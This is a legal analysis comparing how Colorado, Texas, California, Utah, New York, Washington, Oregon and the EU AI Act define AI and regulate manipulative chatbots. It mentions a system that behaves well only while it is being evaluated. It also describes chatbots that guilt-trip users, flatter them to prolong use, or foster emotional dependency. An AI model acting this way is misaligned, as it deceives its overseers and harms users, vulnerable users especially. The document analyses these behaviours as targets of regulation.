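Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), worries about overregulation led legislators to form a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the new approach. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive".

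The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. The bill applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the bill.

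Because the test is computation rather than inference, a system can qualify whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data. Both a program that rejects every loan applicant below a fixed income and a neural network that does the same job can qualify. The EU's long dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI would not matter here, since a regression clearly computes a score.

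The bill then narrows this wide definition by excluding fourteen technologies by name, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spam filters. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they need a person to analyse them and contain no machine learning or large AI models. The bill also excludes conversational software that gives consumers information if nobody intends it for an important decision and its terms of use forbid using it for one.

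The bill also imposes duties only where the technology materially influences a "consequential decision" in one of seven areas, such as employment, housing, lending or health care. Advertising and marketing do not count. The duties would therefore not apply to a streaming service that used a score to decide which customers should see an emotional appeal, even though the score might well come from automated decision-making technology. They would apply to a lender that used a similar score to deny someone a loan.

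Naming excluded tools gives most companies a quick answer, which the EU's definition often does not. But the bill does not define "database" or "calculator", so a company might describe software that ranks customers as a database with a sorting function. The spreadsheet exclusion is better drafted because it depends on what the spreadsheet does, not only on what it is called.

### The definitions side by side

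| Law | Deciding phrase | Human-written rules | Listed exclusions | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of 2023 | "infers, from the input it receives" | Can count, as in knowledge-based systems | None | The OECD, in a non-binding memorandum |
| EU AI Act | The same phrase | Excluded if they only execute automatically, but expert systems count | None in Article 3(1); four groups in the guidelines | The European Commission without binding force, national authorities and courts, and finally the Court of Justice |
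| Texas House Bill 149 | "infers from the inputs the system receives" | Not addressed; probably count if the software combines them to reach new conclusions | None | The attorney general when enforcing, and the courts |
| California Assembly Bill 2885 | "infer from the input it receives" | Not addressed; background documents conflict | None for AI, but a list for automated decision systems | The courts, and the enforcers of each statute that uses the definition |
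| Utah, generative AI | "trained on data" and "non-scripted outputs" | Do not count on their own | None | The Division of Consumer Protection and the courts |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | "uses computation to generate output" | Count | Fourteen technologies, including calculators, databases and some spreadsheets | The attorney general, who can make rules, and the courts |

The definitions give very different results for a trained spam filter. It is an AI system under the Commission's guidelines and very probably under Texas law. Colorado excludes it by name, and in Utah it is not generative AI because it doesn't hold conversations. None of these results depends on whether the filter works well or harms anyone.

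### Who can settle a doubtful case

Companies can consult the EU's guidelines, although these contradict themselves in places. Texas has no similar guidelines for its definition. The attorney general has almost exclusive power to enforce the rules on AI systems, and the state's AI Council may not issue binding rules or guidance. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* identifies only one express grant of rulemaking power, which lets the Department of Information Resources run a programme for testing AI systems. Individuals cannot sue, and a company that receives a notice has 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can go to court. Many disputes may therefore end before a judge has to decide what "infers" means.

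Colorado's attorney general can make rules to clarify the new law after taking written comments and holding at least one public hearing. The bill mentions rules on what it means to "materially influence" a decision, with examples and presumptions. Such rules normally bind companies, unlike the Commission's guidelines, so Colorado could resolve its unclear cases faster than the EU.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "joint interpretation agreement" with a company and the relevant agency, clarifying in advance how a state law applies to the company's AI technology. A company with a partly scripted chatbot could seek one to clarify whether its product is generative AI. It would first have to show that it has enough money and expertise, and that its product could bring consumers substantial benefits. The agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of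 a year each, and the office can end it at any time.

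## What the EU AI Act prohibits once software counts as AI

Software that counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act can still pressure customers without breaking the Act, because each of the Act's two bans on manipulation applies only if several conditions are all met. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

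| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | The same |
| Means | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
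| Decision | The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group has happened or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person has happened or is reasonably likely |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each condition. Like its separate guidelines on the definition of AI, they don't bind courts. The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025, but its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), made the guidelines applicable only after formal adoption in every official language. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, all the language versions have been available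 since 29 July 2025.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The original proposal for the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final Act defines none of the three.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice, spoken messages hidden under other sounds, and "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Read broadly, misdirection could include a web page with a bright "Accept" button and a faint "Decline" button, though few people would call that subliminal.

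Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, often by exploiting biases or circumstances. A system might play background audio that makes users anxious, or use someone's personal data to write messages that exploit their weaknesses. The ban can also cover open pressure, such as a cancellation chatbot that repeatedly pleads with customers, because Recital 29 of the Act includes people who notice the attempt but cannot control or resist its effect.

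Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam, and a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. Telling users that they are talking to a machine reduces the risk of deception but doesn't rule out a violation. A chatbot that invents facts by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

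### Does anyone have to intend the manipulation?

The European Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum both conclude that the ban applies even if no human intended to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. In the Commission's view, the ban also covers systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, or because manipulating people earned better feedback during training. On this reading, the makers of the cancellation chatbot could not defend themselves by pointing out that they never wrote its guilt-tripping messages.

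A court could instead hold that the technique must be deliberate even if its effect need not be, because the Act applies "purposefully" to the technique and "objective, or the effect" to the distortion of behaviour. That reading would exempt many learned systems and leave companies with little reason to find out what their models had learned. The European Commission's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

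The guidelines also make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. They give no test for distinguishing incidental manipulation from learned manipulation. The exception should be hard to use for the cancellation chatbot, because its training rewarded the result that the guilt trips achieved.

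### When influence becomes material distortion

Material distortion means that a technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to act differently. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires a person to understand the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour.

The guidelines borrow much of this test from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law that applies whether or not AI is involved. A regulator has to prove only that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. This is slightly easier to prove than what the text of Article 5(1)(a) requires, because the Article applies the words "reasonably likely" to the harm and not to the decision.

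Regulators normally consider how a manipulative technique would affect an average member of the group the system targets. That works for a web page that every visitor sees, but less well for a chatbot that writes a different appeal for each customer. The European Commission therefore allows regulators to examine the effect on a particular individual when manipulation is highly personalised.

Its example of unintended distortion is a well-being chatbot. The provider wants to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and has not taken suitable precautions.

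Experiments can provide evidence of distortion. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed in a chat longer after a manipulative goodbye than after a neutral one. A regulator could use the same kind of comparison to show that a technique changes behaviour. The regulator would still have to show that the change was substantial and likely to cause significant harm.

### What counts as lawful persuasion

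The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its methods, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear. Manipulation is usually hidden and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Personalised recommendations are persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control their preferences. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy is manipulative.

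A language course may use subliminal techniques if it tells learners about them and they freely consent. Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Complying with other laws, such as those on data protection, makes a violation of the Act less likely but does not rule one out.

These signs are enough for clear cases, but many sales messages fall between the two descriptions. The guidelines say that persuasion involves explaining the AI system's objectives and functioning. It is more sensible to treat this explanation as evidence of persuasion than as a requirement, because advertising rarely includes one and a strict reading would mean that most AI-written adverts do not count as persuasion. If a chatbot truthfully tells a customer that leaving means losing an old price, the message is probably lawful even if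 the chatbot does not explain how its makers trained it.

### How much harm is significant?

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission interprets it to include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide would meet the threshold, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally would not.

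Small psychological harms to one person may accumulate over time, and brief effects matter more if they occur frequently. For example, hundreds of guilt trips over a year could seriously affect someone who depends on a companion app, even if each one is trivial. Different kinds of harm can also combine. In one of the European Commission's examples, addictive design causes anxiety and depression, which then lead to insomnia and other health problems.

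It is less clear whether small harms can add up across many people. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require individual effects to be "always material and significant in each case". If an AI system tricked ten million shoppers into paying €3 each, they would lose €30 million in total, but none of them would suffer significant financial harm. On the plainest reading of that requirement, Article 5(1)(a) would not apply.

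Two companion apps that imitate human emotions can be treated differently under the ban depending on the harm they are likely to cause. In one example, the app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with potential harms that include suicidal behaviour. The European Commission presents this as the kind of harm the ban addresses. In another, the app increases engagement but does not otherwise manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, so it falls outside the ban. A company could not distinguish between these cases by measuring only how long people chat.

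Regulators should also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events unrelated to the system. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention precautions, so the European Commission has in effect added a defence for companies that take reasonable care, which a court would not have to accept.

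### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Under Article 5(1)(b), a regulator must prove material distortion and significant harm, but does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission considers that people in the vulnerable groups this provision covers are already less able to make one.

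| Source of vulnerability | Example that the ban may cover | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Age: children | An AI toy that offers rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | AI systems that help children learn or play |
| Age: older people | A system that uses reduced cognitive capacity to sell unnecessary insurance | A robot that helps with daily life |
| Disability | A therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacities to sell expensive medical products | An app that disabled people cannot use because of its poor design |
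| Social or economic situation | A system that targets poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans | Targeting based on someone's phone model or travel habits |

Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as specific social or economic situations. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. To be prohibited, a companion app that exploits a lonely adult would therefore have to violate Article 5(1)(a), unless the person also belongs to a protected group. This is a substantial limit, since lonely people are an obvious market for such apps.

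A system that disadvantages poor people because of accidental bias in its training data does not automatically exploit them. But the European Commission would treat the provider as exploiting them if the provider knew that the system was discriminating unlawfully and was likely to cause significant harm, and did nothing to correct it.

The harm condition is easier to meet for these groups. Risks that are acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children, and the guidelines recommend caution where the evidence is uncertain. For example, a game might use AI to study each child's behaviour and then give unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, with possible harms including lost sleep, poor school results and social difficulties. An adult who played the same game too much might find it harder to show significant harm.

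Some practices seem to fall under both bans. The European Commission would apply Article 5(1)(a) if the technique would work regardless of a person's vulnerability, and Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets a protected group's vulnerability.

### Why most commercial dark patterns escape

The European Commission says that dark patterns are examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5(1)(a) "when they are likely to cause significant harms". That condition probably excludes most dark patterns in online shops, even those driven by AI. They usually lead to an unwanted purchase, an extra month's fee, some lost time or disclosed personal data. These losses can be unfair without being significant for any one customer.

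Suppose the cancellation chatbot uses guilt to persuade someone to keep a €10 monthly subscription for three more months. The chatbot is an AI system, its technique is arguably manipulative, and the customer has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. But a loss of €30 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The answer might change if the chatbot kept a heavily indebted person in an expensive loan, or discouraged someone with a gambling problem from closing their account.

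The Act's threshold of significant harm still applies when AI makes a dark pattern more effective. If a learned system chose the length of a false countdown for each shopper, a practice that was previously outside the Act could meet several of its conditions, but the shopper might still lose only a few euros. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it remains the more promising way to challenge dark patterns in ordinary purchases and subscriptions.

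The European Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and carries the highest fines. If Article 5 banned every small nudge by an AI system, companies might abandon harmless personalisation, and regulators would have to handle many trivial complaints. Consumer law can deal with many of the lesser harms.

However, the fine is a maximum, and authorities can impose less for lesser harm, which weakens the argument based on its size. Consumer law also cannot fill every gap, because Article 5 protects people outside commercial settings too. For example, an employer's AI system that manipulated staff in minor ways could fall below Article 5's threshold without being covered by consumer law.

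The threshold is harder to defend because the Act does not define subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques, vulnerabilities or significant harm. Some flexibility is useful, because a precise list of techniques would soon be out of date. But a company that misjudges these terms faces the Act's highest fine, and a regulator may prefer to use a consumer law with fewer conditions to prove.

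### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for violating either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A large company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €35 million, because 7% of its turnover is only €14 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans in most cases. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation.

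*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some providers. Subject to some exceptions, the Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. The Office would therefore normally be responsible for a companion chatbot made by the company that developed its language model. A national authority would usually be responsible for a subscription service that built its cancellation chatbot on another company's model.

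Whether any authority had brought a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by December 2026 is unconfirmed. The European Commission illustrates both bans with hypothetical examples, and the two Bulgarian cases before the Court of Justice rely on the right to an explanation, not on Article 5. A slow start would be unsurprising, since the European Union cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the companies involved, so outsiders will be able to see how it applies the bans.

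### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged and added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

The new bans are easier to apply because they describe a forbidden output, so a regulator does not have to prove that the system distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. Under the Act itself, a provider that did not intend its system to produce such material is still responsible if that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For manipulation, the comparable test appears only in the non-binding guidelines. Legislators could write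 that test into the Act too, but a manipulative conversation would be much harder to describe as precisely as an intimate image.

The Digital Omnibus also lowered the maximum for some of the Act's fines on small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for violating Article 5.

Both manipulation bans in Article 5 also apply to older AI systems. Article 111(2), the transitional rule for these systems, generally exempts high-risk systems from the high-risk duties if they are already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. But the amended rule applies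 "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5", so an AI system that has been on sale since 2024 is subject to both bans now, even if its design never changes.

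## US state laws on manipulation by AI systems and chatbots

American states have regulated manipulation by AI more narrowly than the EU has. Texas prohibits AI systems intended to cause self-harm, violence or crime. Other states regulate companion chatbots, which are meant to sustain a social or emotional relationship, and some have begun to restrict the tactics these chatbots use to keep children talking. Almost none of these laws cover the cancellation chatbot, even though it is clearly AI.

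### Texas and the intent requirement

Texas House Bill 149 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm, violence against others or crime. The ban is now section 552.052 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*.

Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls the law's definition of AI expansive and notes that the law applies to ordinary companies as well as large technology firms. For manipulation, the breadth of the definition matters much less than the word "intentionally". Widening the definition to include all software would make the countdown clock count as AI, but the clock would remain lawful under this section because its author wanted to sell things, not to hurt anyone. If Texas instead removed the intent requirement, the ban could reach any chatbot that encouraged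 a suicidal user, even under the current definition and whether or not its makers intended the harm.

Intent is hard to prove when an AI system learns its behavior through training. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to agree with users because that keeps them talking, and the chatbot then agrees with a user's plan for self-harm. The company intended to prolong conversations, not to encourage self-harm. Texas law lets the attorney general demand a description of the training data and the metrics the company used to judge performance, but these would probably confirm that the company's goal was engagement.

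Intent is easiest to prove for scripted programs, which are the least likely to meet the definition of an AI system. If someone wrote a fixed series of daily dares that ended in self-harm, the script would be strong evidence of intent, but the program would probably not be an AI system because it would infer nothing.

The law also requires courts to presume that a company used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. A company is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, or if the company discovers the violation through feedback or its own testing. The discovery clause doesn't expressly require the company to then fix the problem. The penalty for a curable violation that a company doesn't fix is between $10,000 and $12,000, and a company can be fined up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

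An earlier version of the bill also barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, under a heading about circumventing informed decision-making. That could have covered a chatbot designed to lie about prices, though probably not one that relied on guilt without saying anything false. The provision defined those practices by reference to existing Texas consumer law, so dropping it removed less protection than it might seem.

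### Which chatbots count as companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a general-purpose assistant might qualify even if its maker never advertised it as a friend. California kept this definition in Senate Bill 1119, a child safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

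The New York State Legislature's *Section 1700* (2025) lists specific features instead. To count as an AI companion, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembers and comforts its users but never asks them unprompted questions about emotions could be a companion in California but not in New York.

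The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of a later bill, the California Broadband & Video Association found California's definition too broad and recommended New York's. New York's list of features gives companies more certainty but is easier to avoid, because a developer could remove the unprompted questions and leave the rest of the product unchanged.

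Washington and Oregon each followed one of these models. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) resembles California's law but doesn't mention social needs. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses New York's three features.

All four states exempt customer service bots. California exempts a bot "used only for customer service", and New York and Oregon exempt systems that serve solely that purpose. In Washington, a customer service bot seems to lose the exemption if it both sustains a relationship over time and produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A cancellation chatbot might do both if it remembered a customer's last three attempts to leave and pleaded with them each time. The other three states would almost certainly exempt it.

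*Oregon SB 1546*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, warns that Oregon's law could apply to a retailer whose support portal follows up on recent purchases. That seems unlikely if the portal does nothing else, because the exemption applies regardless of how well the software can converse. The risk is greater for a tool with mixed purposes, such as a shopping assistant that also chats about a customer's divorce.

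California, Washington and Oregon also exempt video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. New York's definition has no such exemption, so a game character with all three companion features could count as a companion there. Oregon exempts smart speakers without further conditions, but California and Washington exempt them only if they don't sustain relationships or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

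Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots applies only to programs that use generative AI to hold conversations resembling those with a therapist. It requires suppliers to disclose that the chatbots are not human and limits advertising in the conversations.

### Whether a scripted companion counts

Imagine a companion app with no learned model. It stores the user's name, asks every evening whether they felt lonely that day, and offers three buttons. Each button leads to a message that an employee wrote, and anyone who presses "Goodbye" sees "I'll be so sad without you." This could affect a lonely teenager much as a language model's message would, but most of the laws probably don't cover it:

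| Law | How it describes the technology | Does it cover the scripted companion? | Main remedy | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Generative AI, excluding purely scripted output | No | Action by the Division of Consumer Protection | May 2025 |
| New York | A system that builds models through automated analysis and uses "model inference" | Probably not | Action by the attorney general | November 2025 |
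| California SB 243 | A system that can "infer from the input it receives" | Probably not | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Machine learning and related technologies that "use data to train statistical models" | No | Action under the state's consumer protection act | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | AI, which it leaves undefined, or "algorithms that recognize emotion from input" | Unclear | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2027 |
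| California SB 1119 | The same as SB 243 | Probably not | Civil penalties, and damages for harmed children | 1 July 2027 for most duties |

Washington's definition most clearly excludes expert systems, even elaborate ones, because it has the training requirement that Texas dropped from its own bill. New York's definition probably excludes them too, because people build those systems' models by hand. In California, an app that combined hundreds of written rules to compose new replies would be a closer case than one with three buttons.

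Oregon's wording is more open to dispute. If the scripted app let people type and searched their messages for words such as "sad" or "lonely", a lawyer could call that search an algorithm that recognises emotion. New York uses a similar phrase but defines it as a kind of artificial intelligence, which rules out that argument. Oregon's legislators may have intended the same limit, but they didn't include it in the law.

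A product that mixes scripts with a learned model is easier to classify. The product in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues inserted prewritten goodbyes into a GPT-4 conversation. A similar product could be an AI companion in all four states if it also had the relationship features that each law requires. Oregon's duty concerns what the whole companion does, so an operator would have only a weak argument that inserting a prewritten goodbye is not "generating" a message.

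### Which tactics the new laws restrict

New York's law does not ban manipulative tactics, but it requires operators to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thinking, under the New York State Legislature's *New York § 1701* (2026). Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, under *New York § 1702* (2026). SB 243 takes a similar approach, but adds a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and break reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts SB 243 with the newer Washington and Oregon laws, which place stronger limits on engagement techniques.

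These limits protect minors. Washington's apply if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors, and Oregon's apply if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. California's SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Adults in California might therefore receive those protections too if an operator chooses not to check ages.

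| Tactic | Washington | Oregon | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing distress or causing guilt when the user tries to leave | Restricted | Restricted | Not named, but discouraging breaks and claiming to feel emotion are restricted |
| Praise | Excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent | Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context |
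| Romance | Restricted | Restricted as a statement suggesting that the chatbot is human | Restricted |
| Presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship | Restricted | Not named | Restricted |
| Secrecy | Encouraging minors to withhold information from trusted adults | Not named | Encouraging children to conceal their use |

Washington and Oregon restrict what a chatbot says when someone tries to leave, and the restrictions closely match the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Both states list simulated distress, loneliness and abandonment, and both cover guilt. A goodbye such as "You're leaving already?" might qualify, depending on how a court reads its tone. The message that tempted a user with an unseen selfie fits less well because it relies on curiosity, though in Washington it might count as a statement designed to discourage taking breaks.

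Under these provisions, a regulator has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures against a listed tactic. It doesn't have to prove material distortion or significant harm, as it would under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. This makes a case much simpler to bring, although an operator isn't necessarily in breach if its chatbot occasionally uses one of the tactics.

Some of these rules still depend on intent. Washington's covers praise "designed" to prolong use, but if a language model learned to flatter users because flattery kept them talking, it is unclear whether anyone designed the praise for that purpose. Oregon's rule on rewards has the same weakness because it refers to the purpose of the rewards. California's rule is better suited to systems that learn their behavior because it depends only on whether the praise is excessive and out of proportion.

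SB 1119 also limits children to one hour at a time and two hours a day with a companion chatbot, and bars push notifications, unless a parent adjusts the settings. Companies can't use dark patterns in the design of the required features and controls. That rule would apply to a fixed settings page that hid the parental controls, even though the page itself contains no AI, because it belongs to a companion chatbot. The rule wouldn't apply to a countdown clock on the same app's subscription page.

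California's special chatbot protections for minors may lapse for the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes the duties towards known minors in SB 243, including the three-hour reminders. It gives no separate date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. In between, the state would still require crisis protocols and general warnings.

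MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but named only eleven: the four compared here, plus Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. All the laws include crisis protocols and reminders that the user is talking to AI, and most restrict emotional manipulation or similar conduct towards minors. Some states apply these restrictions to every user so that companies don't have to verify ages. New York legislators also considered a 2026 bill against companion features unsafe for minors, but whether it became law is unconfirmed.

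### What a harmed user can recover

Oregon's law may prove the most expensive for companies. A user who has lost money or suffered another injury can claim $1,000 for each violation without proving a loss of that size. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each guilt-tripping message counted as a violation, fifty would cost a company $50,000, while a court that treated the whole conversation as one violation would award $1,000 or the user's actual damages.

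Washington makes any violation of its AI companion chatbot law an unfair or deceptive act under its general consumer protection law, so nobody has to argue separately that a listed tactic was unfair. Individuals can sue, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

Under SB 1119, a child can recover only actual damages. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious distress. A teenager who kept chatting for an extra hour because of a guilt trip would probably recover nothing. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Only prosecutors can enforce the ban on dark patterns, because the child's right to sue doesn't cover that section.

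### California's older bot law

California made a rule against deceptive bots before it defined AI. Since July 2019, section 17941 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* has prohibited using a bot with intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The rule applies only when the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. It exempts anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot.

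California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition applies whether or not the software learned or inferred anything. Using a scripted sales assistant called Emma, with a photograph and a false claim that only two items remain, could violate the law as easily as using a language model.

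Whether an account is a bot depends on whether its activity is automated or done by a person. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, suggested that a customer service account might not be a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. A company could also argue that prewritten replies are "the result of a person" because an employee wrote them. But this reading would exempt a typical bot, such as an account that automatically posts the same advertisement thousands of times.

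The law is weak because, like Texas's, it requires proof of intent. A prosecutor must show an intent to mislead people about the bot's identity and a purpose of knowingly deceiving them about the content. Once the company discloses the bot, this law no longer restricts what the bot says, so the bot can plead with customers repeatedly. The law gives individuals no right to sue, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, though plaintiffs may try to rely on the state's unfair competition law.

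California's *AB410* proposed adding the state's definition of AI to this law and extending the term "bot" to applications that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Whether the bill passed is unconfirmed.

### What a federal override would remove

Congress can override state laws, and the wording of an override could matter as much as any definition in those laws. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reported in 2025 that Texas enacted House Bill 149 while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation. Critics of state regulation argue that differing requirements make compliance difficult and that a single national framework would be better. The requirements do differ, since Washington makes companies remind minors every hour that they are talking to AI, while Oregon requires a reminder only every three hours. But MultiState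 sees the states converging on similar rules for companion chatbots, and it reported in mid-2026 that comprehensive federal legislation remained stalled. No override is confirmed to have been enacted as of December 2026, so companies should treat the state laws as binding from their start dates.

If Congress barred states from enforcing laws that regulate "artificial intelligence systems", the Texas ban and the companion chatbot laws would be obvious targets because they apply to AI by name. Oregon's law would be a target even though it leaves AI undefined, because it regulates "artificial intelligence companions". A general ban on deceiving consumers would probably survive, and a state could still use it against a chatbot that gave a false price. Washington could no longer enforce its list of forbidden tactics, but its attorney general could still try to prove that a particular attempt to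 make a user feel guilty was unfair under ordinary consumer law.

Laws that target automation or design would be harder to classify. The original text of California's bot law doesn't mention AI, so the law might survive an override, but AB 410 would make it more vulnerable by adding AI to the text. California's new social media law requires companies either to exclude everyone under 16 or to withhold "addictive" features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, from that age group (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). An override limited to AI systems would probably leave this law in force, although a platform could argue that the override applies because a learned system chooses what appears in the scroll.

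If Congress overrode state AI laws but exempted those that protect children, most of the limits on manipulative tactics would remain because they apply mainly to minors, but New York's notices for adults could disappear. If Congress instead blocked any state law "as applied to" AI, the override could also reach general consumer law. A scripted chatbot might then face stricter state rules than one built with machine learning that sent the same messages.

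## European rules that apply with or without AI

The restarting countdown clock falls outside the EU AI Act, but it broke European law long before that Act existed. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead or pressure consumers, whatever tools they use. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act adds a rule for online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may still change the proposal.

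### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, step by step

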